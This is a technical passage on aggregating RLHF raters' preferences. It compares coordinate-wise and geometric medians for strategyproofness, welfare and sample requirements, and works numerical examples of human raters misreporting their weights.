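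Voting on each feature separately can even produce an outcome that every voter likes less than some alternative. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* notes that voting by committees is generally not Pareto efficient. Suppose three features can each range from −1 to 1, and three raters have weights (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3). Two of the three raters dislike each feature, so the rule sets all three features to −1, which is worth −1 to each rater. Setting them all to 1 would be worth 1 to each rater.

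No rater in this example gains by lying alone, but two can gain by trading votes. If the first rater pretends to like the second feature and the second rater pretends to like the first, both features go to 1 while the third stays at −1. The two liars get 3 each, and the third rater gets −5. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that the one-dimensional median is strategyproof for groups as well as for individuals. Group strategyproofness doesn't carry over to several features, because two raters can each give up a vote they care little about.

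### Where the assumption holds

Suppose a chatbot receives questions about two political disputes, 70 percent of them about the first and 30 percent about the second. On each dispute it can argue for a proposal or against it. The first feature is 1 for an answer in favour on the first dispute, −1 for an answer against, and 0 for any answer about the other dispute. The second feature works the same way for the second dispute. If the policy argues in favour with probabilities q₁ and q₂, its features are

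z₁ = 0.7 × (2q₁ − 1) and z₂ = 0.3 × (2q₂ − 1).

The policy can choose q₁ and q₂ independently, so z can be any point in the rectangle [−0.7, 0.7] × [−0.3, 0.3]. The same holds for any number of disputes. The rule in effect polls the raters on each dispute, and the chatbot always argues the majority's side, even if the raters split 51 to 50. The raters have no reason to lie, though many developers would not want such a chatbot.

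The feasible set is a rectangle because each type of question affects only one feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the feasible set for any collection of queries with two possible answers each. Every query contributes a line segment in the direction in which its two answers differ, and the feasible set is the sum of these segments, a shape called a zonotope. The zonotope is a box only if every segment is parallel to a feature axis, meaning that the two answers to each query differ in a single feature. If the chatbot also receives a third kind of question, whose answers differ on both features, the rectangle becomes a hexagon.

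Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the rectangle assumption by having raters vote on queries instead of features. A rater's weights determine which answer they prefer for each query, and the group decides each query by a rule under which an extra vote for an answer never hurts that answer's chances. They prove that this is strategyproof for any zonotope, since a rater's utility is a sum over queries and the choice on one query doesn't limit the choice on another. The method requires knowing how often each query will come up, and each query must have exactly two candidate answers, whereas a chatbot that writes free text has an enormous number of possible replies.

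### A lie that pays when features compete

When the feasible set is not a box, raters can manipulate the coordinate-wise median even with only three raters and exact weights. Suppose the only outputs are the two from the earlier two-rater example, a with features (1/2, 1/2) and b with features (3/4, 0). Policies can mix them, so the feasible set is the line segment between them. The raters' weights and the value of each output to each rater are as follows.

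| Rater | True weights | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 3 | (0.6, 1) | 0.80 | 0.45 |

With honest reports, the medians are 0.6 and 0.4. Output a scores 0.50 and b scores 0.45, so the rule picks a. If the first rater instead reports (1, 0), the median on the first feature stays at 0.6, but the median on the second falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The score of a drops to 0.40 while b's stays at 0.45, so the rule picks b. The first rater's utility rises from 0.70 to 0.75, while average utility falls from about 0.63 to 0.55.

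The first rater likes the second feature, and their own weight on it was the median. By reporting zero they moved the median away from their true weight, as Moulin's argument predicts. The lie still benefits them because b has more of the first feature, which they value more, and no available policy offers that much of the first feature without less of the second. They would have no such reason to lie if the feasible set were a box. A policy could then combine the high values of both features, (3/4, 1/2), and the rule would choose it whether the second median was 0.4 or 0.2.

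One rater can move each median only as far as the neighbouring report, which limits the harm from misreporting. In a large group with closely spaced weights, that shift is small and changes the choice only when two policies are nearly tied. This example has only three raters, and the gap between neighbouring weights is wide enough to change the choice.

Economists found similar problems in voting well before RLHF. *Voting by Committees under Constraints* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 2005) gives an example with three voters and two objects, x and y, of which the group can choose at most one. An object needs all three votes to win. The first voter's ranking, from best to worst, is both objects, x alone, y alone, and neither. They can't vote for both, so they honestly vote for x. The others vote for y, and neither object wins. If the first voter switches to y, then y wins, which they prefer to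 getting neither.

Their general results are more encouraging for linear rewards than for separable preferences. When voters can have any separable preferences, ruling out some combinations makes every non-dictatorial rule manipulable, with few exceptions. For additive preferences, where a subset's value is the sum of its objects' values, the result depends on which combinations are feasible. Barberà and colleagues show how to split the objects into blocks so that any feasible choice in one block is compatible with any feasible choice in another. The group can decide each block separately but has to decide on the objects within a block jointly. For example, if a chatbot's detail and brevity conflict but its tone can vary freely, a designer might hold a separate vote on tone but would need a joint rule for detail and brevity. The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions, so it is only a rough guide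 to policies with continuous features.

### How close real policies come to a box

The usual features of a chatbot's answers are not independent. In an example from *Aggregation*, a very helpful response can't avoid some risk of harm. This rules out some combinations of features, which violates the rectangle assumption. *Aggregation* presents the example as a case where preferences are not separable, but preferences are always separable under a linear reward.

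The assumption also becomes harder to satisfy as the number of features grows. A box with d features has 2ᵈ corners. With only one prompt, each corner must be the feature vector of an actual output, because no mixture of other points in the box lands on a corner. Ten features would therefore require at least 1,024 outputs, one for every combination of extremes. Having many prompts makes this easier, as the chatbot with two disputes shows, but only if different prompts let the policy adjust different features. A large language model typically has thousands of internal features, and developers didn't design them to vary independently.

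A designer can sometimes choose features that make the assumption hold. If the feasible set is a tilted rectangle, for example, new features that run along its sides turn it into a box. The raters then vote on these new features, which may be harder to interpret. No such change of axes will turn a triangular or hexagonal feasible set into a box.

Kleine Buening and colleagues leave restricted classes of policies to future work. A neural network of limited size is one such class, since training that changes its tone on one topic may also change it on others. For tasks with several steps, they assume that the features form a box when averaged over the situations a policy reaches. This assumption is harder to satisfy, because early choices determine which later situations arise. Their proof gives no bound on what a rater could gain when the feasible set is only approximately a box.

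Even a perfect box is not enough under the usual training objective. Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, most often a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The pessimistic median rule has no such penalty. Suppose a chatbot can answer for or against a single proposal, with a feature of 1 or −1, and the original model does each half the time. If the penalty is one times the divergence, the best policy for a median weight μ has

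z = tanh(μ),

which rises smoothly with μ instead of jumping from −1 to 1. The size of the median now matters as well as its sign.

If three raters have weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the median is 0.4 and the chatbot argues in favour about 69 percent of the time. If the middle rater reports 2 instead, the median rises to 0.9 and the share of favourable answers rises to about 86 percent. The middle rater's utility rises from about 0.15 to 0.29. The lie benefits all three raters here because they all want more favourable answers, but the middle rater would have the same reason to exaggerate if the lowest weight were −0.9.

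## How many raters and comparisons the rule needs

The pessimistic median rule loses welfare for two reasons. It aims at a median when the goal is an average, and it works from estimated weights instead of the true ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound both losses in one theorem. Suppose that k raters each answer n comparisons honestly and that the rectangle assumption holds. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

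SubOpt ≤ C₁ × √(d × ln(k/δ) / k) + C₂ × k × √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n) × c(z₀).

Here z₀ is the features of the best policy, and c(z₀) is the largest of the raters' coverage coefficients for it. The constants C₁ and C₂ are unspecified. The logarithm appears because all k confidence sets have to contain the true parameters at once. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second, which shrinks as each rater answers more comparisons.

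The only coverage that affects this bound is that of the best policy. By a separate theorem in the same paper, the rule is approximately strategyproof when the rectangle assumption holds, but the limit on a rater's gain from lying depends on the policy that the data cover worst. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the same welfare bound holds if raters exaggerate their weights without changing any signs. They also prove a bound of the same form for tasks with several steps.

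### Where the two terms come from

Write θ̄ for the average of the raters' true reward parameters, μ for their coordinate-wise median and ẑ for the features of the policy that the rule picks. The loss splits into two parts:

⟨θ̄, z₀ − ẑ⟩ = ⟨θ̄ − μ, z₀ − ẑ⟩ + ⟨μ, z₀ − ẑ⟩.

The first term is the loss from using a median. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the raters as independent draws from a population whose weights have spread σ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. According to their lemma, the median and the average of k such raters differ by about σ/√k on each feature, so by at most about σ√(d/k) in total distance. The effect on welfare is this distance times the length of the policy features. The theorem treats that length as a constant, but a corner of the box [−1, 1]ᵈ has length √d, so for this box the first term is of order d/√k.

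The second part is estimation error. A policy's score is its value under the worst median that the confidence sets allow. As long as those sets contain the true parameters, the earlier argument for pessimistic choices limits this part to

⟨μ, z₀⟩ − (score of z₀),

which is how far the worst allowed median undervalues the best policy.

To bound this amount, Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the true parameters with the worst-case ones, one rater at a time. On each feature, the median moves by no more than the changed rater's weight does. They conclude that each change lowers the value of the best policy by at most about f × c(z₀), where f, the radius of the confidence sets, is of order √(d/n). Adding up k such changes gives the factor k.

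### One rater, or many who agree

With a single rater, the median and the average are the same vector, and the bound reduces to √(d/n) × c(z₀). This is the rate Zhu and colleagues proved for data from one reward parameter.

When all k raters have the same reward parameter, the median and the average again agree and the first term disappears, but the factor k stays. The obvious approach in this case would be to pool the data and fit one parameter to all kn comparisons. The error from pooling is of order √(d/(kn)) × c(z₀), which is smaller than the rule's bound by a factor of k × √k, or k^1.5.

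Suppose 100 raters who agree each answer 1,000 comparisons involving ten features, and the coverage coefficient is 1. With constants and logarithms set to one, the pooled bound is 0.01 and the median bound is 10. To bring the median bound down to 0.01, each rater would have to answer a million times as many comparisons. Adding more raters who agree lowers the pooled bound but raises the median bound.

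Kleine Buening and colleagues also remark that no RLHF algorithm in their setting can have a worst-case loss below order √(d/n). Their only proof is a citation of a construction by Zhu and colleagues, which has a single reward parameter. If k raters share that parameter, they supply kn comparisons in total, and the same construction gives a lower bound of order √(d/(kn)). The remark therefore doesn't show that the factor k is unavoidable.

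### The bound in numbers

To turn the theorem into numbers, set the constants and logarithms to one and let the policy features fill the box [−1, 1]ᵈ. Suppose that raters' weights on each feature have a standard deviation of 1, and that the comparisons test every feature equally and independently, so that the matrix Σ is the identity. The best policy is then at a corner of the box. Its length and its coverage coefficient are both √d, and the bound becomes

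d/√k + k × d/√n.

With ten features, the first term falls to 1 at 100 raters. With that many raters, the second term falls to 1 when each answers a million comparisons, or 100 million in total. If the average weight on every feature is 0.5 or −0.5, the best policy has a welfare of 5, so this much data would guarantee a loss of at most 2 out of 5.

The developer needs (d/ε)² raters and (d/ε)⁶ comparisons per rater to bring each term down to ε. Halving the error takes four times as many raters and 64 times as many comparisons per rater, or 256 times as many comparisons in total.

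If the number of comparisons per rater is fixed, adding raters eventually makes the bound worse. With 1,000 comparisons per rater and ten features, the bound is lowest at six raters, where it is about 6, and rises to about 33 at 100 raters. Both figures exceed the welfare of the best policy in the example.

These figures leave out the logarithms. With δ = 0.05, including them raises the requirement from 100 raters to about 990, and from a million comparisons per rater to about 195 million.

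Uneven coverage also increases the number of comparisons needed. If one of the ten features has an entry of 0.01 in Σ instead of 1, because few comparisons test it, the squared coverage coefficient rises from 10 to 109, and keeping the second term the same size takes about 11 times as many comparisons. Even one rater with such a list raises the bound, because the bound uses the largest coefficient of any rater.

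The largest hidden factor comes from γ, the lowest curvature that a comparison can contribute to the log-likelihood. The radius f contains 1/γ, so the required number of comparisons contains 1/γ². As before, L is the longest feature vector and B the longest reward parameter. The formula for γ that Kleine Buening and colleagues use gives these values:

| Product LB | 1/γ² with their formula | 1/γ² with 2LB, as the proof by Zhu and colleagues requires |
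|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 91 |
| 3 | 490 | 164,000 |

For a task with H steps, the product is multiplied by H. Even with five steps and LB = 1, the formula gives about 23,000.

LB is larger in the ten-feature example than in either row. A corner of the box has length √10, or about 3.2, and a rater whose ten weights have a spread of 1 typically has a reward parameter at least that long. LB is then about 10, and 1/γ² is nearly 500 million.

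This greatly overestimates the actual error. The formula assumes that every comparison is as lopsided as the most lopsided pair possible, and it ignores that predictable answers contain less noise as well as less information. Standard large-sample theory accounts for both, and under it the required number of comparisons grows with one over the typical curvature, not with 1/γ². If the feature differences follow a normal distribution, the factor is about 9 in most directions and about 40 in the direction of the rater's own weights.

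A loose constant is still a problem because the developer has to choose a radius before running the rule. A radius based on the worst-case γ would give very large confidence sets. For most features, the plausible medians would then include both positive and negative values. Any value of such a feature other than zero would lower the policy's worst case, so the rule would set those features to zero whatever the raters wanted.

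### Whether the factor k is real

The factor k may come from the proof rather than the rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues add up the effects of k separate changes, as if each could push the median further. A median doesn't accumulate changes like that, so the factor can be removed with the following argument, which is not in their paper.

When numbers in a list change, the median moves no further than the largest single change, however many numbers change. Let t be the size of that largest change. If every number rose by exactly t, the median would also rise by exactly t. Each actual new number is no higher than it would be in that case, so the median rises by at most t. By the same reasoning, it falls by at most t.

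In the example with Σ equal to the identity, each rater's weight on each feature is uncertain by about √(d/n). The median on each feature is then uncertain by about √(d/n) too. The best policy has a value of 1 or −1 on each of the d features, so the total effect on its value is at most

d × √(d/n).

The number of raters no longer appears. With ten features, this falls to 1 at n = 1,000, while the published bound falls to 1 at n = 1,000,000. The next table compares the two when each term contributes an error of ε.

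| Features | ε | Raters | Comparisons per rater, published bound | Comparisons per rater, without the factor k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 15,625 | 125 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 400 | 64,000,000 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 1 | 400 | 64,000,000 | 8,000 |

The figures in the last column still leave out logarithmic and curvature factors. A curvature factor between 9 and 40 would raise the 1,000 comparisons to between 9,000 and 40,000.

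The shorter argument needs data that determine each weight separately. Good coverage of the best policy does not ensure this when features vary together in the comparisons. In that case, the published proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues has a gap. It bounds the change in the median by the rater's error, measured with Σ, and this step can fail unless Σ is diagonal.

If three raters have weights (0.3, 1), (1, 0.3) and (−0.4, −0.4), their median and average are both (0.3, 0.3), so the best policy in the box [−1, 1]² has features (1, 1) and a welfare of 0.6. If one output has more of both features than the other in nearly all comparisons, the answers determine the sum of each rater's two weights very precisely, so they cover the best policy well, but they give little information about the difference between the weights.

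Suppose also that the estimates are exact, but the confidence sets allow any rater's two weights to shift by 0.4 in opposite directions. The first rater's weights could then be (−0.1, 1.4) and the second's (1.4, −0.1). Each rater's weights would still have the correct sum, but the median of the three raters would be (−0.1, −0.1), so the best policy scores −0.2 or less. The rule instead picks the neutral policy (0, 0), whose score and welfare are both 0.

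The loss stays at 0.6 as long as the differences are this uncertain, no matter how precisely the sums are known. It is just as large with thousands of raters of each kind, so the first term of the theorem can't account for it. The loss arises because the median takes its first weight from one rater and its second from another, so errors that would cancel within one rater's utility no longer cancel.

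When each feature is well covered, on the other hand, even the bound without the factor k probably overstates the error. Research on training a model across many computers shows how accurate a median of separate estimates can be. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), a central server asks m machines for a gradient, the vector that shows how to adjust the model. Each machine computes its gradient from its own n data points, and some machines may return arbitrary values. The server guards against these by taking the coordinate-wise median. As restated in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), the error when all machines work properly is of order

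√(d/(nm)) + s/n,

apart from logarithms and the scale of the gradients, where s is a bound on skewness. With 100 machines, 1,000 data points each and ten features, the first term is 0.01, which is what pooling would give. The second is only 0.001 × s. The working machines all draw their data from the same distribution, so they correspond to raters who agree. Their errors largely cancel in the median, much as they would in an average.

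The pessimistic rule gives up most of this benefit. Its worst case allows all 100 estimates to be wrong in the same direction by the full radius, which almost never happens when errors are independent. Pessimistic averaging has the same weakness, because its penalty is the average of the raters' penalties and doesn't shrink as more raters join. A confidence set built around the median itself could be much smaller, but Kleine Buening and colleagues don't analyse such a set, and it would need its own proof that raters can't exploit it.

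### When the median and the average disagree

More raters and more comparisons help only if the median approaches the average as the group grows. The lemma behind the first term assumes independent raters and a limit on extreme weights, but these assumptions don't guarantee that the median approaches the average.

Consider one feature that can range from −1 to 1, such as the length of a chatbot's explanations. Suppose 70 percent of the population find long explanations slightly annoying and have a weight of −0.1. The other 30 percent depend on them and have a weight of 1. The mean weight is

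0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 1 = 0.23,

so the best policy sets the feature to 1 and has a welfare of 0.23. The median weight is −0.1, so the median rule sets the feature to −1, for a welfare of −0.23. The loss is 0.46.

No amount of data removes this loss, and adding raters makes it more certain. With 11 raters drawn at random, the people who want long explanations have about an 8 percent chance of forming a majority. With 101 raters, the chance is below one in 10,000.

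The sample median can be at least t below the mean only if at least half of the raters have weights that low. In their proof of the lemma, Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the share of such people in the population, but then wrongly treat that share as well below one half. In this example, 70 percent of the population have weights 0.33 below the mean, so a gap of 0.3 between the median and the mean becomes almost certain as k grows, whereas the lemma implies that it becomes ever less likely.

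The same problem affects a corollary, which says that the rule achieves at least 1 − O(√(d × ln(k/δ)/k)) of the best policy's welfare if that welfare is fixed and positive and there are enough comparisons. This share would approach 100 percent as the number of raters grows, whereas exactly strategyproof rules can guarantee a share of at most 1/k without the rectangle assumption. For the population above, however, the ratio of the rule's welfare to the best policy's approaches −1.

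Two assumptions would repair the lemma. The population median must equal the population mean on every feature, and enough people must have weights close to that value. A normal distribution meets both. The second excludes a population split evenly between weights of −1 and 1, where the mean is 0 but the median of an odd number of raters is always −1 or 1.

The March 2025 preprint by Kleine Buening and colleagues contains neither condition. In the abstract of the final version, published at NeurIPS the same year, they again state that the rule converges to the optimal policy as the numbers of raters and samples increase, and the only assumptions they mention there concern policy coverage.

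A weaker condition is enough when the policy features fill a box, because then only the sign of each median affects the policy. With exact weights and a range from −1 to 1, the loss on a feature is zero if the median and mean weights have the same sign, and twice the size of the mean weight if their signs differ. The mean and median of any distribution are at most one standard deviation apart, so in a large group this loss is at most about two standard deviations per feature.

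When the signs agree, the rule's loss can be much smaller than the first term of the bound. Suppose the raters' weights on each of ten features follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The median of 100 raters then has a standard error of about 0.125, so it has the wrong sign on a given feature in about one in 30,000 samples. The expected loss from using the median is almost zero, although the first term of the bound is 1.

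The loss in a skewed population is one consequence of removing the incentive to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues find a related trade-off in ordinary RLHF. If raters always choose the output they prefer, their answers show only the direction of their preferences, and RLHF converges to a strategyproof vote on each query. But if their answers are noisy, the choice probabilities also reflect how strongly they feel, and raters can manipulate those probabilities to steer the policy.

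A developer who knew about the minority in advance could require only a quarter of the raters, instead of half, to set this feature high. The rule would still be strategyproof when weights are exact, and in this example it would pick the best policy. But the developer would have to fix that threshold before collecting the comparisons and base it on other evidence, because raters would have a new reason to misreport if their answers affected the threshold.

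## The geometric median as the alternative

The coordinate-wise median decides each feature without regard to the others. When the policy features fill a box, deciding this way removes a rater's reason to lie, but it can lead to a policy that every rater dislikes. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the raters' vectors, treats each vector as a whole. Engineers use it to combine updates from many computers when some of the computers may be faulty or hostile. With raters, it avoids policies that everyone dislikes, but it gives individual raters a reason to lie.

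### One unit of pull per rater

Suppose k raters report vectors θ₁, …, θₖ. The geometric median is the point g that minimises

‖g − θ₁‖ + … + ‖g − θₖ‖.

Moving g a short way straight towards θᵢ reduces that rater's distance by the length of the move, however far away θᵢ is. Each rater therefore pulls g towards their own vector with a force of exactly 1, and g comes to rest where the pulls cancel:

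(θ₁ − g)/‖θ₁ − g‖ + … + (θₖ − g)/‖θₖ − g‖ = 0.

If the geometric median g lies exactly on one rater's vector, it stays there as long as the other raters' pulls sum to a vector of length at most 1. Under an average, a rater's pull grows with distance, so one rater can drag the average anywhere.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe this as "one voter, one vote with a unit force". They show that the coordinate-wise median follows the same principle if force is measured on each feature separately. A rater then has a separate pull of size 1 on every feature, whereas the geometric median gives each rater a single pull of size 1 to divide among the features. For example, if g is near the origin, a rater with weights (1, −6) under the geometric median pulls with a force of 0.16 on the first feature and 0.99 on the second.

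Because each pull is limited, a minority of liars cannot drag the geometric median arbitrarily far. Suppose there are T honest raters and S liars, with S smaller than T, and let Δ be the distance from the honest raters' own geometric median to the furthest honest vector. At a point r away from that median, with r greater than Δ, the honest raters together pull back with a force of at least T × √(1 − Δ²/r²). The liars can pull away with a force of at most S. The two can balance only if

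r ≤ Δ / √(1 − (S/T)²).

With four liars and six honest raters, the limit is 1.34 Δ. With 49 liars and 51 honest raters it is 3.6 Δ, and with equal numbers there is no limit.

### What one rater can gain

The bound limits the damage from lying, but a rater may still benefit from shifting the result slightly. To measure this benefit, El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that each rater has a target vector and wants the group's vector to be as close to it as possible. The gain factor is the distance between the group's vector and the target after an honest report, divided by that distance after a lie. A rule is α-strategyproof if the gain factor never exceeds 1 + α.

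Their simplest example has three raters. Suppose one reports (0, 0), and another reports a vector so far to the right that it always pulls the median horizontally. The third rater's target is (0, 1.73). The median is the point where the three equal pulls cancel, which requires them to be 120 degrees apart. If the third rater reports honestly, the median is therefore (0.5, 0.87), at distance 1 from the target. Reporting (0, 2.60) instead moves the median to (0.75, 1.30), at distance 0.87, for a gain factor of about 1.15.

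No small change to the geometric median would remove this incentive. Kim and Roush proved in *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* (1984) that, for raters who want to minimise straight-line distance in the plane, every continuous, strategyproof rule that treats raters alike is a generalised coordinate-wise median along some pair of axes. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) extended the result to any number of dimensions under slightly different conditions: the rule must treat raters alike, return the common vector when everyone agrees, shift with the raters when they all shift equally, and prevent any single rater from moving the result arbitrarily far. Every such strategyproof rule picks a fixed rank, such as the median or the second-lowest value, on each of a fixed set of perpendicular axes. With three or more raters, the geometric median meets all four conditions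 but doesn't pick fixed ranks along fixed axes, so it cannot be strategyproof.

The gain factor has no upper limit either. To prove this, El-Mhamdi and colleagues divide V raters equally among the vectors (X, 1), (X, −1), (−X, 1) and (−X, −1), where X is large, so the raters are polarised on the first feature and close together on the second. Their geometric median is the origin, and an additional rater can move it only to points where the others' combined pull is at most 1.

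Near the origin, the others resist a move along the second feature X² times as strongly as a move along the first. The points to which the additional rater can move the median therefore form a flat ellipse, X² times as long as it is wide. An honest rater whose target is outside the ellipse pulls the median to the point on the edge where the others' resistance points away from the target. On a circle, this would also be the reachable point closest to the target, but on a flat ellipse it can be far from the closest one, because the direction of the pull and the perpendicular to the edge can differ by almost a right angle. By misreporting, the rater can then move the median along the edge and remove most of the remaining distance to the target.

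With enough raters, the proof guarantees a gain factor of at least (1 + X²)/(8X). This bound is 12.5 for X = 100 and grows without limit as X increases.

However, the distances in the proof are tiny. The honest outcome is only V^(−3/2) from the target, which is a billionth when V is a million. If the target is at a fixed distance from the other raters' median, the gain factor approaches 1 as the group grows, because a single report moves the median by an amount of order 1/V. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a large gain requires a very precisely placed target, and they consider strong incentives to misreport unlikely in practice. Kleine Buening and colleagues measure gain as a difference, not a ratio, so the gains in this proof would be negligible by their measure.

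### Many raters from one population

A second theorem gives a limit on the gain factor for typical groups. It assumes that the other raters' vectors have finite average length and are drawn independently from a distribution with a smooth density on a convex region. It also assumes at least five features, which helps because in high dimensions few vectors fall close to the median, where they would create kinks in the sum of distances and complicate the proof.

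Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the average distance, evaluated at the population's geometric median. It shows how strongly the population resists a small move in each direction. With enough raters, the gain factor is very likely to be at most 1 + SKEW(H), plus an arbitrarily small tolerance, for every target and every lie. Here

SKEW(H) = max over unit vectors u of ‖Hu‖ / (uᵀHu) − 1.

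The theorem doesn't say how many raters are enough.

If the resistance is the same in every direction, as it is for a normal distribution with equal spread on all features, SKEW is zero and the incentive to lie vanishes as the group grows. Otherwise, SKEW depends on Λ, the ratio of the strongest resistance to the weakest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that SKEW lies between (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and Λ − 1, and that the lower figure is exact with two features. It is also exact for any number of features, by Kantorovich's inequality, a standard result about matrices. The limit on the gain factor is therefore (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ), which is 1.25 for Λ = 4 and about 5 for Λ = 100.

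Λ may be small even when polarisation is strong. For a two-feature normal distribution with ten times as much spread on one feature as on the other, Λ is about 2.7 and the formula gives a gain factor of 1.13. With a hundred times as much spread, the factor is 1.34. (The theorem requires five features, but the formula can still be evaluated for two.) The large factors in the earlier proof came from a population with nobody near the centre, whereas a normal population has raters there who resist moves in every direction.

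El-Mhamdi and colleagues simulated the effect of polarisation. They drew 500,000 vectors from two-feature normal distributions with variances c and 1/c, and added 5,000 strategic raters who shared one target, about 1 percent of the votes. They used a heuristic to choose a vulnerable target and a grid search to find a profitable lie. The gain from lying increased with c, as the theory predicts. However, the experiment tested a coalition instead of a single liar, and a grid search can miss the best lie.

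Lying could also escalate. A strategic rater does best by reporting a vector that is closer than their true one to the directions in which the others disagree most. If everyone does this, the reported vectors become flatter than the true ones, and raters gain more from lying further. Eventually, raters could ignore everything except the most polarised feature. The paper raises this possibility but doesn't prove or simulate it. Escalation would also require raters to know or guess how others report. In offline RLHF, raters could respond to earlier lies only over successive rounds of data collection.

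### Raters who care more about some features

So far, we have assumed that raters care equally about distance in every direction. If a rater cares more about some features, we can multiply differences between vectors by a matrix S before measuring their length. The limit on that rater's gain then depends on S⁻¹HS⁻¹ instead of H.

Suppose the population is polarised on the first feature, and therefore resists moves along the second nine times as strongly as moves along the first. For a rater who cares equally about both features, Λ is 9 and the gain factor is at most 1.67. If the rater instead gives the first feature three times the weight of the second, Λ is 81 and the limit is 4.6. If those weights are reversed, Λ is 1 and the rater gains nothing by lying in a large group. The incentive to lie is therefore strongest for raters who care most about the polarised feature.

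El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose the skewed geometric median as a remedy. It multiplies all reports by a matrix Σ, takes the geometric median, and then undoes the multiplication. A suitable Σ weakens pulls along polarised features. For a rater with matrix S, the incentive disappears in large groups if the resistance matrix of the skewed rule is proportional to S². (Their theorem prints the square root of S, but a corollary in their appendix derives S², which is what the formula requires.)

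The designer would need to know S, and it is an open problem whether a suitable Σ always exists. By the same corollary, no single Σ works for two raters whose matrices are not proportional, so the remedy fails whenever raters disagree about which features matter most.

### From a nearby vector to a good policy

These results don't carry over directly to RLHF, where raters care about the policy, not the group vector. Suppose the algorithm knows the reported weights exactly, and the policy features can take any value in the box [−1, 1]². As before, the best policy for a group vector sets each feature to 1 or −1 to match the sign of the group's weight. Three raters have weights (1, −6), (1, 1) and (−0.1, −0.1).

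| Rule and first rater's report | Group vector | Policy features | Utility of rater 1 | Utility of rater 2 | Utility of rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median, honest | (−0.1, −0.1) | (−1, −1) | 5 | −2 | 0.2 |
| Geometric median, reports (1, −1) | (0.43, −0.08) | (1, −1) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median, honest | (1, −0.1) | (1, −1) | 7 | 0 | 0 |

When everyone is honest, the geometric median lies exactly on the third rater's vector, because the other two raters' pulls add up to only 0.93. The first rater uses almost all of their pull on the second feature, where the third rater already agrees with them. By understating their weight on the second feature, the first rater turns their pull towards the first feature. The two pulls then add up to 1.48, which is enough to move the median away from the third rater's vector.

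The lie reduces the distance between the group vector and the first rater's true weights only from 6.00 to 5.95, a gain factor of about 1.01. Yet the rater's utility from the policy rises by 40 percent. A small move in the group vector can change a sign, so a small gain factor doesn't rule out a large gain in utility.

The lie also raises average utility from about 1.07 to 2.33, the highest possible. But the geometric median reaches the best policy only if the first rater works out a lie that benefits them, while the coordinate-wise median reaches it with honest reports.

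Wojtowicz and colleagues describe strategyproofness in terms of menus. A rater's menu is the set of policy features they can obtain by changing their own report while the other raters' reports stay fixed. A rule is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always gets the rater their favourite item on the menu. Under the coordinate-wise median, the first rater's menu contains all four corners of the box, and an honest report gets them the best one. Under the geometric median, the menu also includes (1, −1), but an honest report gets them (−1, −1).

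In a large group, a single report barely moves the geometric median, so one rater can change the policy only if some weight of the median is already close to zero. Profitable lies are therefore rare, but no theorem bounds how much utility a rater can gain from them.

### What the geometric median does better

The geometric median always lies in the convex hull of the reports, which is the set of all their weighted averages. At any point outside the hull, every pull would be partly towards the hull, so the pulls could not cancel. The coordinate-wise median can lie outside the hull. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of three raters with vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), since two of the three raters give each feature a weight of zero. If the vectors were proposals for dividing a budget, none of the money would be allocated. The geometric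 median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

In RLHF, the geometric median also ensures that no feasible policy is better for every rater than the one chosen from honest reports. The geometric median is a weighted average of the raters' weights, so the chosen policy maximises the same weighted average of their utilities. A policy that every rater preferred would have a higher weighted average, so no such policy exists. This holds for any set of feasible policies, whether or not it is a box.

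The coordinate-wise median gives no such protection. For the three raters above, it scores all policies in the box [−1, 1]³ equally, and a tie-break that sets every feature to its minimum gives each rater −1, when the policy (1, 1, 1) would give each of them 1. According to Kim and Roush, this kind of inefficiency is unavoidable in three or more dimensions for strategyproof rules of the type they study.

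The earlier example of raters with weights (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3) shows the trade-off between the two medians. The coordinate-wise median gives each rater a utility of −1, and no rater gains by lying alone. The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the policy sets all three features to 1 and gives each rater a utility of 1. But if the first rater reports (0.2, −0.2, 1.6), the geometric median equals that report, because the unit vectors from it toward the other two reports sum to a vector of length 0.95, which is less than 1. The policy becomes (1, −1, 1), which gives the first and third raters 3 each and the second rater −5. Average utility falls from 1 to 1/3, which is still higher than under the coordinate-wise median.

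The geometric median also does not depend on the choice of axes. The coordinate-wise median of the vectors (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1) is (1, 1), but it becomes (1.5, 1.5) if we turn the axes by 45 degrees. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (2026) studies a rule for the plane that draws the axes at random, so that it favours no direction and the incentive argument still holds for each draw. In a box, however, the designer has no reason to turn the axes, because the proof of strategyproofness depends on voting along the box's sides.

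Units matter more for RLHF, and there the coordinate-wise median has the advantage. Suppose that in the table's example the developer multiplies the second feature by six, which divides every rater's second weight by six. With honest reports, the geometric median moves from (−0.1, −0.1) to about (0.71, −0.17), and the policy changes even though nobody's preferences have. The signs of the coordinate-wise median stay the same under any such rescaling. A language model's internal features have no natural units, so the outcome under the geometric median would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

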